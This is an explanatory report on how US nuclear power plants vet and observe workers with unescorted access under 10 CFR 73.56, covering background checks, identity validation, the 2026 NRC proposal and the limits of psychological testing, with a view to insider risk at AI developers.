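# Access Authorization and Behavioral Observation at US Nuclear Power Plants, and Their Fit for AI Developers

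## What the nuclear rules require and whom they cover

Access authorization is how a company that runs a US nuclear power plant decides who may enter the plant's sensitive areas, or act on its systems, without supervision. The company carries out the checks and makes the decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, sets what the checks must include, approves each company's security plan and inspects whether the company follows it. Behavioral observation is the part of access authorization that continues after a worker gains access. Everyone with access must be trained and must report worrying conduct by others who have it.

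The arrangement interests people outside the nuclear industry because most of the workers it covers hold no government security clearance. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, must also judge for themselves which employees to trust. They employ people who can reach model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

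The governing rule is section 73.56 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.56). The version in force appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, under the title *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. The NRC proposed a broad revision in June 2026, but it is not yet law.

### Insiders, sabotage and the fence

The rule addresses the threat from insiders, people with authorized access who could use it to steal, sabotage, or help others do either. Fences, guards and alarms do little against insiders, who enter with valid badges. 10 CFR 73.1, which describes the adversaries a plant must prepare for, covers both an insider who acts alone and one who helps an armed attack from outside. That help may be active, such as opening a door or disabling an alarm, or passive, such as passing on information.

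The harm the rule mentions most often is radiological sabotage, a deliberate act against a plant or its components that could endanger the public through exposure to radiation. Part 73 also covers theft of nuclear material, but sabotage is the main concern at a power reactor because the fuel is heavy, intensely radioactive once used, and not directly usable in a weapon. The NRC's *Access Authorization Programs* also requires that a person with access pose no threat to interrupt the plant's normal operations.

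A plant's protected area is the zone inside its physical barriers, where guards control who comes in. Vital areas lie within it and hold the equipment whose failure or destruction could expose the public to radiation. Unescorted access is permission to enter either kind of area without an escort. A visitor the plant has not vetted can normally still enter, but someone with unescorted access must stay with them.

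Passing the checks does not give a person access to every vital area. Under the current rule, each licensee (the company that holds the NRC license to operate a plant) must keep a list of the people who may enter each vital area and limit it to those with a continuing need to be there for their work. A manager responsible for that work must reapprove the list at least every 31 days. The licensee therefore reviews a person's need for access separately from their trustworthiness, and much more often.

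### Who sets the standard and who applies it

The rule in the eCFR requires a licensee's program to give "high assurance" that the people it covers are trustworthy and reliable, so that they do not pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety or to the common defense and security. The rule lists the evidence a licensee must gather, such as employment, credit and criminal history, but it does not set a level of debt or a type of conviction that automatically bars a worker. A named employee of the licensee, the reviewing official, weighs the whole record and grants, denies or withdraws access.

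Each licensee writes its access authorization program into a physical security plan, which the NRC must approve. Contractors and vendors may run parts of the program or a whole program of their own, and a licensee may accept their work, but only a licensee can grant unescorted access. The licensee remains responsible for what its contractors do on its behalf.

The rule also uses a similar term, "unescorted access authorization", for a company's certification that a person has passed the checks. A company may certify people without yet granting them access, so companies that have applied for an operating license can have a vetted workforce ready. They cannot grant access until they are licensees.

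For a security clearance, by contrast, a government agency investigates the person and a government official decides whether that person is eligible to see classified information. The employer mostly sponsors the application and reports later concerns. Some nuclear companies also deal with this system. In its June 2026 proposal, the NRC (2026) describes 10 CFR Part 95 as the set of requirements for licensees that need classified information, which ties them to the National Industrial Security Program, the government's program for private firms that hold such material. That system is separate, and a reactor operator can work an entire career without a clearance. The terms are easy to confuse because 10 CFR Part 25, which covers the NRC's own clearances, uses "access authorization" to mean a clearance. Access authorization under 10 CFR 73.56 does not entitle anyone to classified information.

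The government still takes part in the licensee's decision in two ways. It supplies a worker's criminal-history record when the licensee sends in the worker's fingerprints. When the NRC has certified a person as suitable, as it does for its own inspectors, the licensee must let that person in.

The licensee knows the job, sees the worker every day and can remove access within the hour, advantages that a government investigator could not easily match. But it also has a conflict of interest because it needs the workers it judges, sometimes urgently, as when hundreds of contractors arrive for a refueling shutdown. Instead of reviewing each case before the worker goes in, the NRC relies on fixed requirements. For example, the reviewing official must evaluate every item of information the rule requires before granting access.

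### Whom the rule covers

Four groups must be subject to an access authorization program under paragraph (b) of the rule in force:

- people to whom a licensee intends to give unescorted access to protected or vital areas, or whom a licensee or license applicant intends to certify for it;
- people whose duties allow them to take actions by electronic means, on site or remotely, that could harm the plant's operational safety, security or emergency preparedness;
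- people who carry out the plant's protective strategy, including armed officers, alarm station operators and leaders of tactical response teams;
- the reviewing official, and the reviewers who work for contractors' and vendors' programs.

The second group matters most for any comparison with a software company. The rule covers an engineer who never visits the plant but can change its systems over a network, just as it covers a mechanic who works beside the reactor, because both could cause harm. The wording applies to people who can take *actions* with bad effects, so it does not obviously cover someone who can only read a plant's files. Other parts of the regulations protect sensitive security information, which narrows this gap.

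The fourth group is the people who approve applications. Someone who wanted to place an accomplice inside a plant could try to corrupt an approver, so the rule subjects approvers to the same program as the workers they judge. For the same reason, screeners at outside firms that collect background information must pass a shorter set of checks covering identity, local criminal records, credit, three years of employment, and character.

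A licensee may add other people at its discretion, including contractors' staff. Some of the people covered hold what the rule calls job functions critical to the safe and secure operation of the plant. They include reactor operators, armed guards, security managers, network administrators and the managers who grant access. They face extra or more frequent checks, but the legal standard is the same for everyone covered.

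A reasonable guess is that on the order of 100,000 people have access, though the number rises and falls with the season. The United States has more than 90 operating reactors, each with a permanent staff of several hundred or more, and a large traveling workforce moves between plants for refueling and repairs.

The requirement also applies to plants that do not yet operate. Applicants for an operating license and holders of a combined construction and operating license under Part 52 must have a program running before fuel arrives in the protected area. Advanced reactors licensed under Part 53, a newer route that the NRC finalized in March 2026, do not have to implement section 73.56 if they satisfy 10 CFR 73.100(a)(1)(i).

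### From a fingerprint law to the 2009 rule

Congress acted first, with a narrow requirement. The Omnibus Diplomatic Security and Antiterrorism Act of 1986 required nuclear licensees to fingerprint people with unescorted access and submit the prints through the NRC for a federal criminal records check. Private employers ordinarily cannot have prints checked against FBI records unless a law allows it. The NRC implemented the requirement in a companion section, 10 CFR 73.57, which still governs the criminal history check.

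A fingerprint check finds only people with a criminal record. In 1991 the NRC added section 73.56, which made the wider access authorization program mandatory. Part 26 of the regulations, which covers fitness for duty (drug and alcohol testing and, later, limits on fatigue), became the third component of the system.

The NRC moved faster after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the NRC, it advised licensees on September 14 and October 6 of that year to be more alert about whom they let in. In February 2002 it turned some of its advice into formal orders. On January 7, 2003, a further order, EA-02-261, imposed additional access authorization measures on all operating plants. Such an order binds a licensee directly and can take effect at once, as this one did, although the NRC allowed time to carry out the harder measures.

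For several years afterwards, plants worked under a 1991 rule and a 2003 order that added to it. In July 2004 the Commission backed its staff's plan to amend Part 73 so that the rule and the orders agreed, partly to put all the requirements in one place and give the industry regulatory stability. The NRC published the amended rule in March 2009 and gave licensees until March 31, 2010 to comply, more than seven years after the 2003 order. The 2009 text, with later amendments, is the core of what licensees follow today.

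### Rule, regulatory guide and industry manual

A plant's access staff work from three layers of documents, including the regulation, that differ in legal force.

The regulation is legally binding. It specifies some requirements in detail, such as employment checks that go back three years, but leaves other questions open, such as how a reviewing official should weigh an old conviction against a clean recent record.

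Regulatory Guide 5.66 describes a method that the NRC staff will accept for meeting the access authorization requirements. A licensee may propose another method but must persuade the NRC that it works.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade association, wrote the third document, NEI 03-01, as a common manual for running an access authorization program. The NRC endorsed the manual's first revision in April 2004, while the post-2001 orders were still new, and later updated Regulatory Guide 5.66 to endorse the manual in connection with the 2009 rule. The 1991 edition of the guide had endorsed an earlier industry guideline.

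A licensee that commits to the manual in its approved security plan must follow it, and inspectors can hold the licensee to the text. Endorsement alone does not make the manual compulsory. In practice, plants largely share a procedure without the NRC having to write every step.

Shared procedures are useful because nuclear workers move between sites. The current rule lets one licensee rely on checks that another has performed, provided that the other licensee's program kept those checks up to the rule's standard. A contractor who finishes a job at one plant can therefore start at the next without repeating everything. This works only because the receiving plant knows roughly what the first plant did, largely through the sector's common manual.

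### Where the law stands now

The current revision began on May 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Section 5(g) required the agency to revise its reactor security requirements to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the order gave the agency nine months to propose its new rules and eighteen months to finish them. Those deadlines fell in February and November 2026.

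The security rule missed the first date by four months. The White House office that reviews draft regulations held the proposal from May 18 to June 10, 2026, according to a list by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that follows nuclear policy. The NRC (2026) announced the proposal on June 23 as a move from prescriptive requirements, which list the steps a licensee must take, to performance-based ones, which state the result it must achieve. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on June 26, the agency held a public webinar on July 13, and the comment period closed on July 27.

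Besides access authorization, the proposal would change the rules on drug testing, fatigue limits, cybersecurity, spent fuel storage and the handling of classified information.

As far as news coverage up to late November 2026 shows, the NRC has not published a final security rule. In February 2026, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed the rule for November 23, the last day the executive order allowed. By September 1, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), compiled from the agency's planning site, listed it for January 12, 2027.

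Even that date is uncertain. The same timeline had expected a final rule on contested licensing hearings on October 20, but the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that it came out on November 3. The content can change too. After the comment period on the hearings rule, the NRC dropped two of its own proposals, including limits on representation by people who are not lawyers. The June 2026 text on access authorization therefore shows what the NRC wants, but some of it may not be in the final rule.

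Until a final rule takes effect, licensees must follow the current section 73.56 and the commitments in their approved plans. Plants may take time to change their practices even after a final rule is published, as the 2009 rule gave them about a year to comply.

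## Background checks and the decision to grant access

Before a licensee lets anyone into a plant unescorted, it must investigate that person's past. The current rule, in the eCFR, lists seven elements of the background investigation: consent, personal history, identity, employment, credit, references and criminal history. The June 2026 proposal would rewrite only one of them, the proof of identity. Applicants also take a psychological assessment and drug and alcohol tests, and complete training in behavioral observation.

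### Consent and personal history

The investigation cannot start until the applicant signs a consent form, which also lets the licensee share personal information with other licensees and their contractors. The licensee must tell applicants that they may review what it collects and correct anything inaccurate or incomplete.

An applicant may withdraw consent at any time. The licensee must then finish the checks already under way, start no new ones, and record the withdrawal and the reason the applicant gives. Other licensees can see that record, so a person can't withdraw when an investigator is about to find something damaging and then apply to another plant with a clean file. The record can mislead, because someone who found a better job leaves the same kind of entry as someone hiding a conviction, so a later reviewer has to look at what the finished checks found.

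The applicant then fills in a personal history questionnaire. The licensee's program sets most of the questions, but the rule requires applicants to report any earlier denial or unfavorable termination of access. An administrative withdrawal temporarily removes access while a check is completed. Applicants must report one only if it is still in effect or later became a denial or termination for cause.

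The questionnaire is useful mainly because the licensee can check the answers against employers' accounts and FBI records. Someone planning sabotage won't disclose it there, but the check can expose a false job date or an omitted conviction. A mismatch does not prove dishonesty, because people forget short jobs and misjudge what counts as a legal matter. The Nuclear Energy Institute's industry manual, *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014), defines a reportable legal action broadly. The definition includes detentions, citations, arrests and convictions, but not parking tickets or ordinary moving violations. The 2014 text is the manual's fourth revision, and the NRC's guidance still endorses the third, so the 2014 text is better evidence of industry practice than of what the NRC has accepted.

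### Proof of identity

The other checks depend on this one. A clean credit report means nothing if it belongs to someone else.

The current rule requires the licensee to validate that the Social Security number belongs to the applicant and, for foreign nationals, that the immigration status they claim is correct. If the licensee already has fingerprint results, it must also determine whether those results confirm the claimed identity.

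The NRC's *Personnel Access Authorization Requirements for Non-Immigrant Foreign Nationals* (2026), a reminder sent to licensees in February 2026, explains that validating means checking reliable sources independent of the applicant. Licensees can query SAVE, a federal database of immigration status that usually answers within minutes. Contractors have no access to SAVE but can use E-Verify, the government's system for confirming that a person may work in the United States. A licensee may also rely on an expert qualified to recognize forged documents.

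The same notice describes failures of the check. In 2002 the NRC learned that a person had gained unescorted access to a reactor's protected and vital areas using a fraudulent Social Security number and an alien registration card. In October 2017 NRC investigators, working with the Department of Homeland Security, identified several foreign nationals who had unescorted access at US plants without the correct status to work there. The present identity requirement dates from 2009, after the 2002 case. It did not prevent the cases found in 2017, although licensees already had a duty to validate immigration status by then.

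The check can also wrongly count against a visitor who may lawfully conduct business in the country, such as a foreign vendor's specialist, because SAVE may return "not employment authorized" for that person. Licensees raised this problem with the NRC, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary* (2026), the Federal Register notice that announced the reminder. The agency added a note that a licensee may still be able to grant access in such a case.

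### Employment, credit and references

The employment check covers the three years before the application, or the time since the applicant's eighteenth birthday if that is shorter. For the most recent year the licensee must contact every employer, however brief the job. For the two years before that, it need only contact the employer for whom the applicant claims to have worked longest in each calendar month. It must also find out what the applicant did while unemployed.

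Investigators want to know why the person left each job, whether the employer would rehire them, and anything else that bears on trustworthiness. For military service, they check the character of the discharge and any relevant disciplinary action. An applicant who was studying during a gap in employment must show enrollment and grades that indicate they took part.

The employment check can reveal a dismissal for theft, threats or falsified work that may not appear in a criminal record. But it misses a two-week job that went badly eighteen months ago if the applicant worked longer for another employer that month. Many employers also say little about former staff for fear of a lawsuit. When an employer refuses or does not answer within three business days, the licensee must document that and confirm the employment through another source, which may know only that the person worked there. The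 rule requires a "best effort", and a file can meet that standard while containing almost nothing about how the applicant behaved.

The credit check covers the applicant's full credit history, with no cut-off date, and includes a search for fraud or misuse of Social Security numbers. Names and addresses in a credit file can also expose a false identity. Heavy debt can give a person a motive to sell access or information, or leave them open to pressure. But people also fall into debt through illness, divorce or layoffs, which is little evidence of dishonesty. The check is weakest for people who have lived abroad. If their US credit history does not cover at least the last seven years, the licensee must document its attempts to get information from the other country, but those attempts do not have to succeed.

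References must come from outside the applicant's close family and household, and the questions must focus on the applicant's reputation for trustworthiness and reliability. The rule does not specify how many references are needed or who should choose them. If the applicant chooses them, praise is expected and carries little weight, but a hesitant answer deserves a follow-up. A reference can also be unfair, for example when a former colleague has a grudge.

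### The FBI fingerprint check

Section 73.57 governs the last element, the FBI criminal history check. FindLaw's copy shows the text as of January 2, 2025, and the June 2026 proposal would amend only one paragraph of the section, which covers non-power reactors. The licensee submits the applicant's fingerprints through the NRC, which forwards everything the FBI returns. The reviewing official must then evaluate the entire record, no matter how old the entries are.

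A fingerprint check can reveal a conviction under another name because it matches records to a person's prints, while the other checks rely on a name or number that someone could take from another person. It will miss any offense for which police never took prints, and most foreign convictions. An FBI record is also only as complete as the information that police and courts send in. A common gap is an arrest with no recorded outcome, which leaves it unclear whether the person was convicted.

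For this reason the rule bars a licensee from denying access solely because of an arrest that ended in dismissal or acquittal, or one more than a year old with no recorded outcome. Such an arrest can still count alongside other evidence. Before a final adverse decision, the licensee must show the applicant the FBI record and allow at least 10 days to begin a challenge. If the applicant disputes an entry, the licensee may not rely on it to deny access until the FBI confirms or corrects the record.

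Some people need no new fingerprint check, including workers at a facility who hold an active government security clearance, police officers on official duty, and government employees whose FBI records have already had an equivalent review.

### How the reviewing official decides

The official must evaluate every required item before approving access, but can deny it sooner based on disqualifying information alone. An employer's failure to reply can therefore delay approval, but the licensee need not keep investigating someone it already has reason to refuse.

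Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's manual, officials compare what the applicant disclosed with what investigators found, check whether the account is consistent and complete, and consider why any discrepancies arose. An intentional omission is grounds for denial, but an innocent mistake or oversight need not be. The manual also requires officials to consider the potential insider threat and to tell the applicant the basis for any denial.

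Suppose two applicants have the same ten-year-old conviction for theft. One listed it on the questionnaire and has worked steadily since. The other left it out and named an employer who cannot confirm the dates of employment. The second applicant has given the official a current reason for doubt, but a fixed list of barred offenses would treat the two alike.

Although no finding in the background investigation bars a worker automatically, section 73.56 does name four kinds of conduct that are "sufficient cause" for denial:

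- refusing to consent to the investigation;
- refusing to provide personal history or falsifying it, including hiding an earlier denial;
- refusing to let the licensee share personal information with other licensees;
- failing to report an arrest or other legal action that the rule covers.

All four grounds concern the applicant's conduct during the process, and they permit a denial without requiring one. Fixed periods of exclusion come from the drug and alcohol rules. Security staff also face a separate suitability test. The version in the NRC's June 2026 proposal would exclude anyone with a felony conviction that reflects on their reliability.

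The manual uses the term "potentially disqualifying information" for the derogatory facts an official must consider, such as bad reports from employers, criminal history, bankruptcies, tax liens and discrepancies in the applicant's account. The official judges these against the company's own criteria, so two licensees could reach different decisions about the same person. This inconsistency is a drawback of relying on judgment, but discretion also lets an official act on a pattern that no single rule would catch and excuse an old mistake that no longer matters much.

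The proposal would also change the wording of the standard the official applies from "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance". The new wording sounds weaker, but the February 2026 reminder notes that the Commission already treats the two phrases as equivalent when it decides how much regulation is appropriate.

### Why information lasts only 30 days

Information from the investigation is valid for 30 calendar days for use in an access decision. The rule gives no reason for this limit, but the purpose is fairly clear. A credit report or an employer's statement describes the applicant on the day the licensee obtained it, and until the applicant enters a behavioral observation program, nobody at the plant is watching for changes.

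The 30-day period also appears elsewhere in the rule. A worker who leaves on good terms and reapplies within 30 days faces only a short check. A worker loses access after more than 30 continuous days outside a compliant program. The manual lets companies keep completed checks current indefinitely for a person covered by a behavioral observation program. These provisions suggest that the NRC treats about a month as the longest a person can go unobserved before the licensee needs new information.

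The 30-day limit creates a scheduling problem for access offices. If they start the checks too early, the credit report may expire before the last employer replies, but if they start too late, the worker arrives before the decision is made. The June 2026 proposal would keep the 30-day limit.

### One electrician, four gaps

A contract electrician might arrive to work during a refueling outage, when a plant shuts down to replace fuel and make repairs. The electrician held unescorted access before and lost it only because the job ended. If no program has covered the electrician since, how much the plant must check depends on the number of days between the end of that access and the new application.

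| Time since access ended | Employment check | Other background checks | New psychological assessment | New fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | None | Consent, personal history, identity | No | Usually not |
| 200 days | Allowed after entry, within 5 business days | Consent, personal history, identity, credit, references | No | Usually not |
| 400 days | Before entry, covering the whole gap | Consent, personal history, identity, credit, references | Yes | Usually |
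| 4 years | Before entry, covering the last 3 years | Consent, personal history, identity, credit, references | Yes | Yes |

If a worker's access ended 20 days ago, the plant asks for a new consent and personal history and verifies the worker's identity again, but it does not have to call anyone. The reviewing official still decides whether to grant access, based largely on what the previous investigation found.

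At 200 days the rule refers back to the whole background investigation but relaxes the employment check. The electrician may start work before the plant has contacted any employer, as long as the plant completes the check within five business days. For each calendar month, the plant need only contact the employer the electrician worked for longest. It may take another five business days if the delay is outside its control and it knows of no potentially disqualifying information from the past five years. If the check is still incomplete after that, the plant must withdraw access until it is done.

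After 400 days, the plant must finish the employment check before granting access. It contacts every employer from the past year and, for the remaining 35 days, the employer the electrician worked for longest in each month. The electrician also takes a new psychological assessment, because more than 365 days have passed.

An electrician who returns after four years away from the industry is past the three-year limit, so the plant treats them as a new applicant. The employment check covers only the last three years, so it leaves out the first year of the absence. The credit and criminal records cover that year, but a dismissal that appears in neither would be missed. For a worker who returns after two years and eleven months, the employment check covers the whole absence.

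Fingerprinting has a separate rule. An electrician who left on good terms and returns to the same company within 365 days does not need to be fingerprinted again. A different company may accept the criminal history file from the previous company if the electrician requests the transfer in writing and the new company verifies identifying details such as date of birth and physical characteristics.

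The current regulation uses "update" for gaps of 31 to 365 days and "reinstatement" for gaps between one and three years, while the industry manual uses the words the other way round. The June 2026 proposal would adopt the manual's usage without changing the checks.

### Relying on another licensee's checks

A plant may accept a whole access authorization program, or individual elements such as a credit check, from another licensee or an approved contractor instead of repeating the work. The receiving licensee must make sure that the other program kept those elements up to the rule's standard, and the manual requires it to document this.

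The receiving plant uses evidence gathered by other plants but makes its own decision about access. Its reviewing official must consider any adverse information the company knows about, even if another plant has already granted access. If no earlier licensee has reviewed and resolved a piece of potentially disqualifying information, the manual requires the official who discovers it to suspend the person's access until the question is settled.

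Sharing checks in this way risks passing one plant's mistakes on to the next. If the first plant accepts a false Social Security number, the next may receive a complete and apparently sound file under the wrong name. In a February 2026 reminder, the NRC told licensees that use a contractor's identity check to make sure the contractor actually did it.

### Why a denial elsewhere closes the gate

People without unescorted access can usually enter with an escort, but not if another licensee has denied them access or their last access ended other than favorably. In those cases, they may not enter the protected or vital areas "under escort or otherwise", or act on plant systems electronically even under supervision, until a licensee completes the full initial process. The shortcuts for short absences do not apply.

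A complete stranger can enter a plant with an escort, but someone a licensee has examined and found untrustworthy cannot. The rule does not explain the difference, but there is a sensible reason for it. Escorting is a safeguard for people the plant knows nothing in particular about, and in the second case the plant has specific grounds to expect trouble. An escort who is busy with the job can keep a visitor from wandering off, but may not recognize a harmful act by a skilled worker in time to stop it. The ban also stops a contractor from bringing a rejected worker to the next site as a visitor.

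A denial is not necessarily permanent. A second licensee can investigate from the beginning and reach a favorable decision, perhaps because the first relied on a record that turned out to be wrong. But it has to do both before letting the person in.

### The proposal to drop the prescribed identity checks

The June 2026 proposal would still require licensees to verify an applicant's true identity and compare it with any fingerprint results, but it would delete the sentence requiring them to validate Social Security numbers and foreign nationals' immigration status. Comments on the proposal were originally due July 27, and on July 17 the NRC released *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026).

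The specific checks would move into guidance. The NRC's *Access Authorization Program for Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), a draft revision of Regulatory Guide 5.66, says licensees "should" compare a government-issued photo identification with other reliable sources. It says they should also validate either the Social Security number or, for foreign nationals, the claimed immigration status. The current rule requires plants to validate everyone's Social Security number and also the immigration status of foreign nationals. Under the draft, a plant could check a foreign worker's immigration status without validating their Social Security number, although one of the two documents in the 2002 case was a fraudulent number.

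The NRC argues that licensees need flexibility in how they verify identity. It says it would still have reasonable assurance about workers because access information would continue to be reported to the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which maintains the government's terrorist watchlist. Flexibility has some merit, since a valid Social Security number is weak proof of identity if the applicant has stolen both the number and the matching name. A plant might verify identity better with document experts or newer tools.

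The argument from watchlist screening is less convincing. A watchlist search relies on the identity the applicant supplies, so a false name can defeat it. The search also would not have revealed that a worker's immigration status was wrong. The NRC's own known failures involved the two items it proposes to remove from the regulation, and it had reminded the industry about one of them only four months earlier.

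The practical effect would depend on what each plant commits to. Under the draft guide, licensees that adopt it should state in their physical security plans that they have implemented all its elements. Licensees that do so would still have to carry out the checks. A licensee that proposed another method would have more flexibility, and the NRC would have to judge that method without a minimum written into the rule.

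### Speed and depth during an outage

Every day of delay in an outage costs the plant money in lost power sales. Some of the rules are relaxed to ease that pressure, while others stay strict despite it.

The reduced check after 20 days gives up very little, because the worker was under observation until recently. The reduced check after 200 days gives up more, because a person can work unescorted beside safety equipment for up to ten business days before anyone has asked an employer about the previous six months. Many refueling outages last about a month, so a troubling answer could arrive when the electrician's job is half done. The rule is stricter when a company recertifies a worker without granting entry. The company must then complete the employment check and drug screening first, probably because no outage work depends on that decision.

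According to the February 2026 reminder, a plant that urgently needs someone whose file is not ready can instead bring them in under escort, unless another licensee has denied them access. This keeps the investigation intact but takes up an escort's time, so it suits one specialist better than a crew of two hundred.

Much of the screening can happen before the outage begins. A contractor with an approved program can keep its electricians certified between jobs, under behavioral observation and with their checks up to date. They then arrive with no gap to investigate, which leaves the plant more time for applicants it knows nothing about.

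## Psychological assessment

First-time applicants and anyone returning after more than 365 days without access must take a psychological assessment. A psychologist or psychiatrist looks for mental or emotional problems that could make the person unreliable, including problems a background check would miss because no employer or court has recorded them.

### From questionnaire to interview

The current rule in the eCFR requires a licensed psychologist or psychiatrist to conduct the assessment under the ethical principles of their profession. It doesn't name a specific test, but the test must be standardized, objective and professionally accepted, and able to indicate disturbances in personality or psychopathology (mental disorder) that might make the person less trustworthy or reliable.

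Such a test has many scales, each of which turns the answers to a group of questions into one score. The psychologist sets a threshold for each scale in advance, and anyone who crosses one must have a clinical interview. Fixed thresholds make it harder to overlook an unusual result when the plant is short of welders, or to single out an applicant whom someone dislikes. People in critical job functions, such as reactor operators and armed guards, must have the interview whatever their scores.

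If the psychologist finds something that could affect an applicant's reliability, including a medical condition, they must consult medical staff. The reviewing official then receives the results and a recommendation.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2009) added a second assessment for people in critical job functions when it rewrote its security rules. They must repeat the assessment within five years of the last one, and the licensee must administratively withdraw their access if it is late. A psychologist who finds a problem at this stage has 24 hours to tell the reviewing official, because the person already has access to the plant.

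Other workers never have to repeat the assessment unless they go without access for more than a year. A mechanic assessed at 25 could keep access until retirement without being assessed again. After the initial assessment, the plant depends on colleagues and supervisors to notice a change.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would leave the assessment and the five-year repeat unchanged for most plants. It would exempt plants that can show they have no achievable target set, meaning no combination of equipment and operator actions that an attacker could disable to cause a serious release of radiation. A plant would have to show this without counting on guards, alarms or operators to stop the attack. The NRC reasons that insiders at such a plant could do less harm. That is consistent with a rule aimed mainly at radiological sabotage,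 though an insider could still damage equipment or shut the plant down.

### What the tests measure

The best-documented test in the nuclear industry is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which psychologists have used since the 1940s. People taking it mark statements about their feelings, habits and health as true or false. The MMPI-2 has 567 statements, according to *Pain management program outcomes in veterans with chronic pain*, a clinical study that used it. A later version, the MMPI-2-RF, has 338 statements and 50 scales. The newest version is the MMPI-3.

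Scoring software compares each answer sheet with those of a large reference group. The average score on a scale is 50, and psychologists usually treat 65 or more as high. The publisher also sells reports written for nuclear employers. Butcher's *Nuclear Power Facility Adjustment Rating Report* presents the sample case of a 34-year-old electrical engineer with strong references and no history of psychiatric care, who took the MMPI-2 after a nuclear facility offered him a job.

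The table shows some of the MMPI-2-RF scales listed in *Detecting suicidal risk using MMPI-2 based on machine learning algorithm* and what a high score on each suggests.

| Scale | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|
| Variable response inconsistency | The person gave contradictory answers to similar statements |
| Uncommon virtues | The person claims good qualities that few people have |
| Antisocial behavior | A history of breaking rules or conflict with authority |
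| Ideas of persecution | A belief that other people intend to harm them |
| Aberrant experiences | Unusual perceptions or thoughts |
| Emotional/internalizing dysfunction | Low mood, anxiety or difficulty coping |

The first two are validity scales, which help the psychologist judge whether the other answers are meaningful. None of the scales measures disloyalty or intent to commit sabotage, and someone who has agreed to let an intruder in for money may be calm, sociable and free of any mental disorder.

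Krug (1981), in *Development of a formal measurement model for security screening*, proposed another instrument for nuclear plants, a Screening Index that combined 29 psychological variables. Krug estimated its reliability, or consistency, at 0.92 out of a possible 1. Baird and Hammond (1982), in *Nuclear Power*, explained validity as whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and advised using several tests together to improve both reliability and validity.

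Single scales can be much less consistent than a combined index. For a Korean version of the MMPI-2-RF, *Mental Health and Personality Characteristics of University Students at Risk* gives consistency figures from 0.41 for a scale of helplessness to 0.79 for a scale of disordered thinking. A person can therefore cross the threshold on a short scale by chance, which is one reason to talk to them before drawing a conclusion.

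### Do the tests predict conduct at work?

An ideal study of whether a psychological test predicts trouble would admit every applicant regardless of score and record who later caused it. No nuclear plant could do this, because it would have to give access to people its own psychologist had warned about. *MMPI profiles of troubled employees in relation to nuclear power plant personnel* accepts that a conventional predictive study is not feasible in security screening. It bases the case for the MMPI on construct validity, meaning that scores agree with other evidence of the problems the test is supposed to detect. Krug's index rests on the same kind of evidence.

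Comparing troubled employees with ordinary nuclear workers can show that the test identifies people who are already in difficulty, but not that it would have identified them when they applied years earlier.

Military research has come closer to following people over time. *Personnel Screening References with the MMPI* (University of Minnesota, 2022), a bibliography, summarizes an early study of personnel in a field that required both military and scientific skill. The researchers followed them for at least a year to see whether their MMPI profiles matched their emotional stability and job success. They concluded only that the test "may provide an auxiliary screening device", which is roughly how the nuclear rule uses it.

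Most of the recent evidence comes from police and fire departments, because they hire far more people than nuclear plants and test many of them. *Associations Between MMPI-3 and Psychosocial History Findings Obtained in Preemployment Evaluations* (2022) covers 1,294 police candidates, 190 correctional officers, 205 dispatchers and 237 firefighters. It compares high MMPI-3 scores with the personal histories that candidates reported on a questionnaire during the same evaluation. This comparison tests whether scores match a person's past, but it provides little evidence about their later conduct on the job. A candidate who hid a problem on one form may well have hidden it on the other.

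When researchers do follow recruits into the job, the correlations between single scales and later problems are usually small, often between 0.1 and 0.3. With a correlation of 0.2, if half of all recruits scored high and half went on to have some problem, about 60% of the high scorers would have one, compared with 40% of the low scorers. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because employers reject many of the worst scorers, who then never appear in the follow-up.

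Even that evidence concerns unreliability, such as misconduct, poor judgment or breakdown under stress, not sabotage. Sabotage is so rare that no study could collect enough cases, and the motive may be money, ideology, coercion or a grudge that develops years after the test. The two overlap somewhat, since an unstable worker might be easier to recruit or more likely to act on a grudge, but a study of unreliable employees doesn't show how well a test would detect saboteurs.

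### Why most of the people flagged are harmless

The rarity of sabotage is a problem even for a very good test. Suppose 100,000 workers take one, and 10 of them would commit sabotage if they had the chance. Suppose the test flags 80% of the would-be saboteurs and only 5% of everyone else. The 80% is generous, since no evidence shows that any personality test does so well.

The test flags 8 of the 10 saboteurs. It also flags 5% of the other 99,990 workers, or about 5,000 people. Only about 0.16% of the flagged workers, or one in 626, are saboteurs.

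A flag still provides information, since it raises the chance that a worker is a saboteur from one in 10,000 to about 16 in 10,000, but that chance is still tiny. The result depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the problem is among workers. The table applies the same test to a more common problem, assuming that 5,000 of the 100,000 workers will have serious trouble with reliability.

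| | 10 would-be saboteurs | 5,000 unreliable workers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 8 | 4,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 5,000 | 4,750 |
| Missed | 2 | 1,000 |
| Share of flagged workers who have the problem | 0.16% | 46% |

Even a better test that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless workers would flag about 1,000 of them along with the 8 saboteurs. A flagged worker would be more likely than not to be a saboteur only if the test wrongly flagged no more than about one in 12,500 harmless workers.

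Real tests may also flag more than 5%, because the rule requires a threshold on every scale. If a test had ten unrelated scales and each wrongly flagged 5% of people, about 40% would cross at least one threshold. MMPI scales overlap, so the actual figure would be lower, but the psychologist still has to set each threshold with the others in mind. Nuclear applicants also tend to score lower than the public. According to the sample in Pearson's *MMPI-2 Nuclear Power Facility Interpretive Report* (2014), 3.95% of men in the general reference group had a high peak on the hysteria scale, which covers physical complaints and denial of problems, compared with 1.34% of male nuclear applicants in 1994.

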